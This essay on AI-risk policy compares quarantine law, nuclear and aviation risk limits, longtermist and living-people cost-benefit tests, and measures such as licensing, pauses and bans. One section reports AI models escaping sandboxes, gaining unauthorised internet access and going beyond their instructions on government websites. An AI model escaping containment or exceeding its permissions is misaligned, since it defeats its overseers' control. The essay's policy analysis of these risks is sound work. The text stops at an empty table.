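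The condition is harder to meet for people further from the dangerous act. A company that builds a system able to overpower us endangers everyone directly, while a researcher who publishes a faster training method only makes it easier for someone else to build such a system. Free societies rarely punish people for what strangers might do with their ideas.

Evidence is a bigger problem. A blood test can show that a traveller has Ebola, and doctors know how often Ebola kills. Nobody has a comparable test for an AI system that might turn against us, and no such system has killed a large part of humanity. If a state had to meet quarantine law's standard of evidence before restricting AI, it might have to wait until a catastrophe had already happened.

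### Who has to prove what?

Nuclear and aviation regulators avoid this problem by making the operator prove that its technology is safe. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed explicit limits on the yearly risk of death that an industrial plant may impose.

| Who faces the risk | Yearly risk of death | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in dangerous jobs | 1 in 1,000 | The most HSE would tolerate, except for unusual groups such as divers |
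| Members of the public near any large plant | 1 in 10,000 | The most HSE would tolerate |
| Members of the public near a new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for new stations |
| Members of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 | Low enough that HSE would not ask for further costly improvements |

The public limits are stricter because workers know about the risk and have some choice about taking it, while neighbours have none. An operator that meets the limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE first published these limits for nuclear power and later extended them to other industries. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that the people HSE consulted accepted the framework as universally applicable.

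The 4% risk of death over 20 years in the earlier example is about 1 in 500 a year, or 20 times the limit for the public. The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit for an ordinary plant but about five times the benchmark for a new nuclear power station. So even people who think extinction is very unlikely may be accepting a risk from AI that Britain would not want from a new reactor. The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies, because HSE's limits apply to one plant and the forecast covers every AI system in the world.

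Aviation is stricter still. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the American regulator's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane. The chance of each such failure should be around one in a billion per flight hour, or less. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. This second rule could apply to AI even though nobody knows the probabilities. Developers would have to assume that training had given a system the wrong goals, and show that this mistake alone could not cause a disaster.

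The numerical limits are much harder to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate that a reactor's main pumps will fail once in 100 years, and that its shutdown system will fail once in every 100,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, they would coincide about once in ten million years. AI developers have no such failure rates, and a capable system trying to escape control might defeat several safeguards at once. Even for aircraft, the FAA warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. A company could not show that a superintelligence carries a risk below 1 in 100,000 a year, so a strict limit would amount to a ban until the science improved. A ban would also delay any benefits to living people, which HSE's limits do not measure.

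The burden of proof should depend on what the state wants to do. A company that is refused a licence loses a business opportunity, but its staff remain free and it can apply again with better evidence, so it is reasonable to make the company prove safety. If the state wants to imprison a researcher or attack a foreign data centre, the state should have to prove the danger.

### Is force necessary, and how much?

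Coercion is unnecessary if developers would stop voluntarily when their systems became too dangerous. Many probably would if their rivals stopped too, but a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. An enforceable rule can help even if every developer is well-meaning, because it assures each one that the others will stop. But the rule also has to reduce the danger. If a ban in one country only moved the research to a less careful country, it would burden people without protecting anybody.

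Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence may call for "conditional stabilization": if the world would otherwise fail to cooperate and suffer a catastrophe, somebody should take drastic measures in time to prevent it, perhaps including intensive global surveillance. The proposal supports such measures only when they are necessary, but people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether that condition holds.

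In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom explores how far such measures might have to go. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful), but the urn might also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would want to use it, and police could not stop them all. Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another.

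He defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent disasters on that scale. His argument therefore needs no premise about future people.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what full protection might involve. Everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. If it cost $140 per person per year, covering everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He also imagines governments locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city, which could mean detaining a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

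If a policy detained 100 people for each plotter it stopped, and each plotter would have killed a million people, it would save 10,000 lives per person detained. The policy would be justified on a calculation that counts only living people, so leaving out future people does not by itself protect liberty. Quarantine law protects liberty better because it requires facts about the particular person and gives her a quick way to challenge them.

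*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical forum post, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom had anticipated this objection, replying that if one person could destroy the world, a few who wanted to would be enough. He guesses that halving their number might lower the danger by only 5% or 10%. This is a good answer for the most extreme technologies, but the case for watching everybody then depends on an invention that nobody has made, and it is hard to call that adequate evidence.

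Bostrom replies that a surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days before the disaster. One option is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would make oppression more likely. Surveillance could help despots suppress rebellions, and a world government that fell into bad hands might never allow an alternative. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

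An unused surveillance system would also fail the expiry test. A quarantine ends when the patient recovers, but the possibility of a black ball never goes away, so there would always be a reason to keep the cameras. Bostrom adds that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary measures on everybody else. That might prevent a catastrophe, but the superpower would not be accountable to most of the people it controlled.

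Advanced AI doesn't currently require anything like the Panopticon. Bostrom's easy bomb is frightening because anyone could make it in secret, whereas the most powerful AI systems need large data centres full of specialised chips. If a government can prevent the danger by inspecting those data centres, it isn't justified in making everyone wear a camera. For pandemics, Bostrom suggests a similarly targeted alternative, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order and nobody else can buy the machines that make it. But if better methods eventually let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough.

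### A ceiling on harm

Counting only living people limits how much harm a forcible measure can do and still be justified. A measure that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves, in expectation, about 8 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If enforcing it added one percentage point to the chance of a war that kills 5 billion people, it would also kill 50 million people in expectation. The measure would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points to save more people than it kills.

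The ceiling also depends on the initial size of the risk. Eliminating a 5% risk of extinction would save 410 million people in expectation, which equals the harm from about eight extra percentage points of war risk. Eliminating the 0.38% risk estimated by the superforecasters would save only 31 million, so no measure could be worth even one extra point. Counting the benefits of AI that force might delay would lower the ceiling further.

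If 10¹⁴ future people are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in two million would be worth the same 50 million lives. But a longtermist also has to consider that the war might end humanity. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century and a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. On those figures, about one such war in fifty would destroy humanity's future. Each extra percentage point of war risk therefore adds 0.02 percentage points of existential risk, and the measure must remove more than that.

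So a longtermist also has a ceiling, but it is about 30 times higher. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, since a nuclear war would also leave the survivors more vulnerable to other disasters. The longtermist calculation sets hardly any limit on measures such as mass detention, which threaten people but not humanity's survival.

### Does longtermism overshoot?

Shulman and Thornley object that the best-known longtermist argument would justify too much. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, the argument taken literally would allow a government to sacrifice tens of millions of living people to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. That cut would save only about 8,000 living people in expectation.

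Shulman and Thornley's own examples are milder. A government that followed the argument might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks. Strict limits on new technology might also deprive people of cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley think that no democratic government could keep such a programme in place, and that there are clear moral objections to imposing it anyway.

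Ord disagreed in a comment on their paper, arguing that treating people as equally important whenever they live doesn't commit us to enormous sacrifices, any more than treating people as equally important wherever they were born does. A longtermist can accept limits on what morality demands of us, and especially on what we may force some people to give up for the greater benefit of others. She can also be uncertain about her moral theory or value political pluralism. Ord added that some people care about extinction because of the past. They don't want to be the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000 generations, and this reason doesn't depend on adding up the value of astronomical numbers of future lives.

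He also pointed out that his own proposals were modest. He wanted the world to spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream, and suggested 1% of world output as a possible long-term target. He thought this target was close to the $400 billion that Shulman and Thornley recommend for the United States, which he put at 2% of a year's GDP.

Thornley replied that they had meant only the argument from the enormous number of possible future lives, and agreed that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot. He worried that a government can't use those other arguments to set a budget, because they give no figure for how much a programme must reduce the risk per $1 billion it costs. He also noted that the $400 billion would be spread over ten years, so it comes to about 0.2% of GDP a year, a fifth of Ord's long-term target.

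Thornley is right about budgets. A finance ministry needs to know when to stop spending, and it can't work that out from the principle "respect people's rights". But Ord's reply is the better guide to coercion. A limit on what we may do to others stops a longtermist from sacrificing millions of people, and someone who counts only the living needs the same limit to avoid locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't supply that limit, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them.

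Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to commit publicly to policies that pass a cost-benefit test based on citizens' own preferences. Otherwise people may fear that longtermists with poorly supervised power would use the state to burden the living for the sake of future generations. This commitment would reassure people more if they could remove from office anyone who broke it.

In *The Hinge of History* (2021), Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher who helped inspire effective altruism, warns that focusing on humanity's cosmic future can make present problems seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that helps us survive. His examples are Lenin and Stalin, who used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and the Nazis, who used the goal of a "Thousand-Year Reich" to justify theirs. Singer does not accuse today's longtermists of wanting atrocities, but he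 notes that Marx never imagined a regime that would terrorise people in his name. He recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also help present and near-future people.

Readers objected that any view ranking some problems above others could be misused like this. A critic of the young Singer could have warned that his concern for billions of farm animals might someday justify violence against farmers. That is a fair reply if Singer's comparison is meant to show that longtermism is false, but the practical danger remains, and it grows with the size of the promised benefit and the power of the people who believe in it. Singer's alternative is less convincing. He suggests that reducing poverty and improving education are as likely to help at this point in history as almost anything else, but a better-educated world could still build an AI that nobody can control.

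### When the probability is close to one

An argument about living people can also lead to drastic action if the danger seems nearly certain. In a March 2023 article in Time magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die, and called this "the obvious thing that would happen". He hardly needed future generations to make his case. One passage describes the grief of seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she won't get the chance to grow up.

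Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he wanted other countries to be ready to destroy it by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want a treaty that puts all but small collections of AI chips under international monitoring, with military strikes as a last resort, even against a country that threatens nuclear retaliation. Both proposals are for states to use force under an international agreement, not for individuals to attack AI companies.

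If their estimate is right, the arithmetic supports them. Suppose extinction is 99% likely and a credible threat of force would halve the probability. The threat would save about 4 billion living people in expectation, enough to outweigh an 80% chance of a war that kills 5 billion. When the danger is that high, counting only living people hardly limits the coercion that can be justified.

But a high probability of disaster satisfies only some of the conditions for coercion. The strikes must also work. A government that lost one data centre might hide the next one underground and put its army in charge of the research, with less attention to safety. Force might also gain only a few years, and those years would save people only if somebody used them to make AI safer. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even a poor chance is better than certain death. That is true if death is certain, so their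 case depends heavily on a probability estimate that most experts reject.

### Who should judge the risk?

The next table shows how much the number matters. It assumes that a forcible measure would halve the risk of extinction but add one percentage point to the chance of a war that kills 5 billion people.

| Estimated risk of extinction | Living people saved by halving it | After subtracting expected war deaths |
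|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, by 2100) | 16 million | 34 million more deaths |
| 3% (median AI expert in the same tournament) | 123 million | 73 million fewer deaths |
| 10% (the bottom of Hubinger's estimate, within a decade) | 410 million | 360 million fewer deaths |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 4 billion fewer deaths |

If each government acted on its own estimate of the danger, the most frightened one would act first. Shulman and Thornley describe the opposite problem among developers, where the company that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy a risky system. Mistakes in either direction would have the greatest effect if everyone could act alone. Even a well-intentioned government would start a war needlessly if it overestimated the risk.

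The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how this can happen. The American and British governments relied largely on their own intelligence agencies' belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. The leaders who wanted to use force also had the most influence over how the public heard the evidence.

AI companies should not have the final word either, because they profit from a low estimate of the danger. But they know the most about their own systems, so a regulator needs their data and their staff's testimony. Researchers who have spent years warning of disaster also know a lot, but may find it hard to admit that the danger has fallen. A sensible panel would include people from both groups, publish its disagreements as well as its average estimate, and leave the final decision to officials whom voters can remove. Courts could then check whether those officials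 had considered milder measures. Quarantine law already separates these roles to some extent, by keeping the official who issued an order out of its reassessment.

Britain, for example, used a public inquiry to help decide how much risk to accept from nuclear power. When it considered a new reactor at Hinkley Point, the inquiry's inspector, Barnes, proposed that the risk to any member of the public should not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. The Health and Safety Executive kept its looser limit for existing plants but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. The inquiry left the science uncertain, but it let opponents challenge the evidence before the government acted. That opportunity matters most when experts disagree.

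No comparable process exists for force between countries. The United Nations Security Council can authorise military action, but the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies and are the most likely to build a dangerous system, can veto any action against themselves. This makes agreement in advance especially valuable, because a country that has signed a treaty and accepted inspections has less reason to complain when others enforce it. Without such an agreement, a country can object, perhaps sometimes correctly, that its rivals are using a disputed forecast to keep it weak.

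Domestic rules need much less agreement about the probability than airstrikes do. Even on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, a licensing law that halved the risk would save about 16 million living people in expectation, and a parliament could repeal it if the danger turned out to be imaginary. On the same estimate, an airstrike that raises the risk of war by one percentage point would not be justified, and nobody could undo it. Before a state takes a step like that, it should be able to persuade people who don't already share its fears.

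## Which policies survive when merely future people are left out?

Most AI safety laws impose far less on people than an airstrike does, so governments can justify them on weaker evidence. The measures below range from a research grant to a worldwide ban, and we can judge each by four tests. A measure passes the cost-benefit test if people would pay more for the added safety than the measure costs them, and the life-expectancy test if it raises the life expectancy of people alive today. It passes the consent test if it gives people more say over a risk they never accepted, and the longtermist test if it improves humanity's long-term prospects.

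### Public safety research

In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a public centre where researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the country. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in backing.

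At $10 million per life, that money is well spent if it saves six Americans, which means lowering each American's risk of death by about 1 in 60 million. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of the danger, about 1% per decade, need only believe that the centre removes 1/600,000 of that danger. If New York counts only its own 20 million people, the centre has to lower each person's risk by about 1 in 3.6 million, which is still tiny.

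Research like this doesn't delay anyone's medicine or expose anyone to a new danger, so it easily passes the other tests too. The problem is that it is small. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over ten years for AI safety and governance, and $55 million is about half of one per cent of that.

### Disclosure, testing and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it wasn't specific enough. Later amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January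 2027. An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

The New York law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must register, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the threshold at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. People have reason to want a warning of such incidents even if future generations are left out.

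The RAISE Act puts only a small burden on living people. If compliance cost ten companies $20 million a year each, the law would have to save 20 Americans a year to justify that cost. But it also does little to stop a dangerous launch. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and even the larger fine is at most 0.6% of revenue for any company that has to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state now has a dedicated team to enforce the law, so companies will probably comply, but they can comply and still release a dangerous model.

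The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

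The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable, and disclosure also matters for consent, because people can't accept or refuse a risk they know nothing about. However, New York exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law, so the people at risk may not learn what went wrong, even though officials will.

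### Liability, insurance and taxes

If companies have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to prevent it without regulators telling them how. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable in the same way as producers of other defective products. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law.

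Liability works best for disasters that leave the company solvent and the courts open. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose at most $100 billion, whether it kills 10,000 people or everybody. Compulsory insurance helps a little, since insurers would charge reckless companies more, but insurers can also pay only so much. The American system for nuclear accidents provides roughly $16 billion, enough to compensate for 1,600 deaths at $10 million each. As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award punitive damages after small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that the company pays for the risk while it still can.

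Liability looks better when only living people count. By the superforecasters' estimates, most of the danger to people alive today may come from disasters that humanity survives, which are the ones liability can deter. It is less useful to a longtermist who cares mainly about extinction. It also does poorly on consent, because a right to sue afterwards is no substitute for being asked first.

A tax on computing hardware would affect every developer, including those that expect never to face a court. US investment in AI was about 1% of GDP in 2025, so a 1% tax on it would raise about $3 billion a year, three times what Shulman and Thornley would spend on AI safety. If the amount of computing developers can afford doubles every year, having 1% less of it causes a one-time delay of about five days. A 50% tax would delay them by about seven months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points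 out that governments may tax data centres for unrelated reasons, and that it would still be useful for them to know whether the resulting delay is good or bad.

### Licences for the largest training runs

A licence, unlike a reporting rule, makes a company wait for an answer. New York's registration is not a licence, because a company can register without proving anything about safety. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers go through a government testing programme before deploying their most advanced systems. Congress has not passed it. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that as of 4 November 2026 no federal law set general rules for private AI systems.

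OpenAI has endorsed part of the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The company admits that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Bostrom has a similar worry about licensing, which would allow development only when it meets safety standards. He thinks licensing may be better in theory than a ban, but that regulators could find it difficult to write precise enough criteria.

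Voluntary documents also cannot replace a regulator with the power to block a release. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise to block the release of models that had not passed independent safety tests. Requiring a licence would take that decision away from companies that profit from a release, which is a clear gain for consent. The main drawback for living people is that it would delay releases.

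### What a delay has to achieve

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of everyone alive. AI would not prevent all of those deaths, so suppose it prevented a tenth of them from its first day. That would be an extraordinary achievement, equivalent to curing about three in five fatal cancers overnight. A one-year delay would then cost 6.2 million lives. To save as many, it must cut the risk of extinction by

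0.1 × 0.76% = 0.076 percentage points

or about 0.08. The next table gives the same break-even point for other delays.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Three months | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 points | 0.008 points | 0.08 points |
| 10% | 0.02 points | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |
| 100% | 0.2 points | 0.76 points | about 8 points |

With a 5% risk of extinction, a year's delay is worthwhile in the middle row if research during that year removes at least 1/66 of the risk. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the research would have to remove a fifth of the risk, which is possible but far from certain. A three-month licence review would have to remove only a twentieth at that estimate, and less if developers can keep working during the review.

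These figures count lives rather than years of life. A 70-year-old saved from cancer may gain 15 years, whereas extinction would take about 40 from the average person, so counting years would lower the threshold by more than half. If AI also stopped ageing, the 70-year-old would gain as many years as anyone else, and the threshold would not change.

Delay also costs money. Cutting each American's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points saves 33,000 lives, worth $330 billion, or about 1% of a year's GDP. A pause that costs the country 5% of a year's GDP must therefore cut the risk by about another 0.05 points. With that included, the one-year pause in the middle row would need to cut the risk by only about 0.13 points.

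### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause, in August, came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the second pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of cases in which its agents went beyond their instructions on government websites. About four weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was resuming training.

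Both pauses have ended, but KQED reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh this against the danger of unauthorised behaviour.

If the September pause delayed all of AI's benefits by the full four weeks, and AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the pause led to about 480,000 deaths. It would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 17,000 to offset them. The true death toll was surely much lower, since OpenAI's rivals kept working. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company strengthened its containment and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened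 virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Nobody can convert those discoveries into a probability of extinction, but it is plainly better for a company to learn of such escape routes from its own tests than from a more capable model's attempt to escape.

Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a developer uses up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new government powers and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. The automatic end is also a weakness, because the competitor may be only a few weeks behind and less careful. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a joint pause with rival companies but that they might find it hard to agree. A company's own pause also gives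 the public no say, since the company decides when it starts and ends.

### How a pause can fail

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The table groups most of them and adds the usual replies from people who want a pause.

| What could go wrong | What advocates reply |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, and people won't agree to another when it matters | Nobody will know which training run is the last safe one, so stopping early is the better mistake |
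| Work moves abroad, goes underground or shifts to the military under a security exemption | Few companies can make advanced chips, so governments can track them, and armies should get no exemption |
| Countries cheat, or accuse one another of cheating | Large data centres use so much power that inspectors can find them |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | A halt should also restrict chips and research on algorithms |
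| Enforcement requires a powerful apparatus of control | Inspectors would watch data centres, not ordinary people |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | An agreement can state when it ends or what would end it |
| The campaign leads to pointless paperwork, extremism or a backlash from AI companies | Campaigners can reject violence and ask for limits that regulators can measure |

Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession, intensify competition between countries by drawing attention to AI's importance, or leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might reduce. If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, they may ignore the next warnings too. He concedes that even a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by making funding for safety research look moderate.

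Most of the replies are sensible individually, but some conflict. Inspectors who only visit data centres can't stop a mathematician from finding a more efficient way to train AI. If the halt covers algorithms, someone has to supervise researchers and what they publish, and the fear of an apparatus of control becomes much more reasonable. An advocate can avoid this by leaving algorithms alone and keeping the pause short, so that less algorithmic progress accumulates during it. That is a good argument for a pause of months or a few years but a weak one for a halt of decades.

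### A temporary halt or an indefinite ban

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed it, but it binds no government. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a treaty, still in draft, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a hundredth of New York's threshold) and require monitoring of all but small clusters of chips.

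Bostrom describes a milder agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. To break even, a one-year halt of this kind needs the same benefit as any other one-year delay, plus enough to cover the cost of enforcement.

A ten-year halt has to remove much more risk to be justified. The threshold is 0.8 percentage points if AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, and about eight points if it would prevent every death. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, ten years remove 3.3 points, so the halt passes in the first case and fails in the second. It fails in both cases on the superforecasters' estimate, because the whole risk is only 0.38 points. Any added chance of war raises the threshold further.

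A halt with a condition like the statement's does well on consent, because it couldn't end until the public agreed. But old and sick people would have no way to insist on an end date.

An indefinite ban may permanently deprive living people of AI's benefits, and how much they lose depends on how much AI would improve medicine. Cutting everyone's death rate by a tenth would add only about a year to the average life, because an adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age. If that is all AI offers, a permanent ban is better for living people than a launch whose risk exceeds about 3%. The economic gains in Jones's model of AI and growth would raise that limit by a few percentage points. If AI extended lives to 1,400 years, the limit would rise to 97%. Someone who expects little from AI therefore has a fairly strong selfish reason to support a ban.

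Longtermists have less reason to want a permanent ban. If humanity can't reach its potential without advanced AI, giving it up forever could be an existential catastrophe through stagnation. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide an eventual transition to superintelligence. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during a 25-year wait for those geniuses to grow up. If AI could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the wait would have to lower the risk from AI by about two percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive.

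### Refuges and altruistic willingness to pay

Some measures do almost nothing for living people. Shulman and Thornley call them pure longtermist goods, and their main example is the refuge, a large shelter equipped for its occupants to survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would be useful after an engineered pandemic, including one designed with AI. They would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could look for survivors.

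Suppose refuges cost $1.65 billion a year and hold 10,000 people. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a global catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade, so even if every occupant would otherwise die in one, the refuges save 185 lives per decade in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $1.85 billion. The refuges cost $16.5 billion over the same decade, about nine times as much, so they fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A longtermist may still think they are worth the money, since 10,000 survivors could be enough for humanity to recover.

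Shulman and Thornley's solution is to count what citizens would pay for the sake of others, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. They draw on the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when something they are morally committed to is harmed, and that governments should measure this loss by what people would pay to prevent it. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, their total would be $1.65 billion a year, enough to fund extensive refuges.

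American officials have already made similar calculations. When the Justice Department wrote rules on access for disabled people, it noted that the benefits would exceed the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs valued access at only pennies each. In 1989 a court rejected the government's method of valuing environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

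One common objection is that if we count how much people care about benefits to others but ignore how much they care about costs to others, we will pay for more than we want. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for our refuges, so there is no such cost to leave out. Another common objection is that charities should provide things like refuges. But many people will contribute only if they know that others are contributing too, and taxes can guarantee that.

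Altruistic willingness to pay belongs in L, the losses of living people, even though the people it is meant to help may never exist. If nobody alive cared about the distant future, this method would provide no money for refuges. The $5 is an illustration rather than a survey result, and people often promise more in surveys than they would pay. Shulman and Thornley are optimistic that the figure could grow, because environmentalism went from a fringe movement to a major priority in about six decades.

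### The policies compared

The second column of the table gives the main burden on living people, and the third shows how much the measure must lower the risk of extinction to leave them no worse off. These figures assume that each American life is worth $10 million and that AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths. If AI would prevent all deaths, the figures for delays would be ten times higher.

| Policy | Main cost | Break-even cut in risk | Cost-benefit analysis | Life expectancy | Consent | Longtermism |
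|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety research | $10 billion over ten years | 0.0003 points | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disclosure, testing and reporting | Compliance | Under 0.0001 points | Passes | Passes | Passes if the public can see the results | Passes, but achieves little alone |
| Liability and insurance | Higher prices, some delay | 0.0015 points per week of delay | Passes | Probably passes | Weak | Weak against extinction |
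| 1% tax on AI hardware | About five days | 0.001 points | Passes if the money buys safety | Probably passes | Neutral | Passes |
| Licences for the largest runs | Up to three months | 0.02 points | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
| Pause before deployment | Up to a year | 0.08 points | Passes unless the risk is very low | Same | Passes if outsiders help decide | Passes |
| International halt | Ten years | 0.8 points, plus enforcement | Passes only at a risk of several per cent | Same, and fails more easily if AI would greatly extend life | Young people gain, old people lose | Passes if it doesn't cause a war |
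| Indefinite global ban | All of AI's future benefits | About 3 points | Fails unless the danger stays high | Same; with lives of 1,400 years, the danger must exceed 97% | Weak unless people can end it | Fails if it is permanent |
| Refuges | $1.65 billion a year | They don't prevent the catastrophe | Passes only with altruistic willingness to pay | Fails | Passes if taxpayers agree | Passes |

### Would a longtermist policy be much safer?

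Shulman and Thornley claim that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations. They think the best measures, including AI safety research, already pass a cost-benefit test, so a longtermist government's extra spending would go to less effective ones.

Measures can also make one another less valuable, because each leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak destroys humanity's future. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance remove half a percentage point. A warning system that halves the second chance would also remove half a point on its own, but only a quarter of a point once the laboratories are safer.

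This claim is convincing for germs. With AI, however, the most burdensome measure may be a long delay, through which living people would lose mostly lives rather than money. We can test the claim with the best launch dates from Bostrom's timing model, in which a successful launch gives everybody about 1,400 more years of life. We use the delay that is best for humanity's survival to represent the longtermist policy.

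| Starting risk and yearly fall | AI risk removed by the best delay for living people | By the best delay for survival | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
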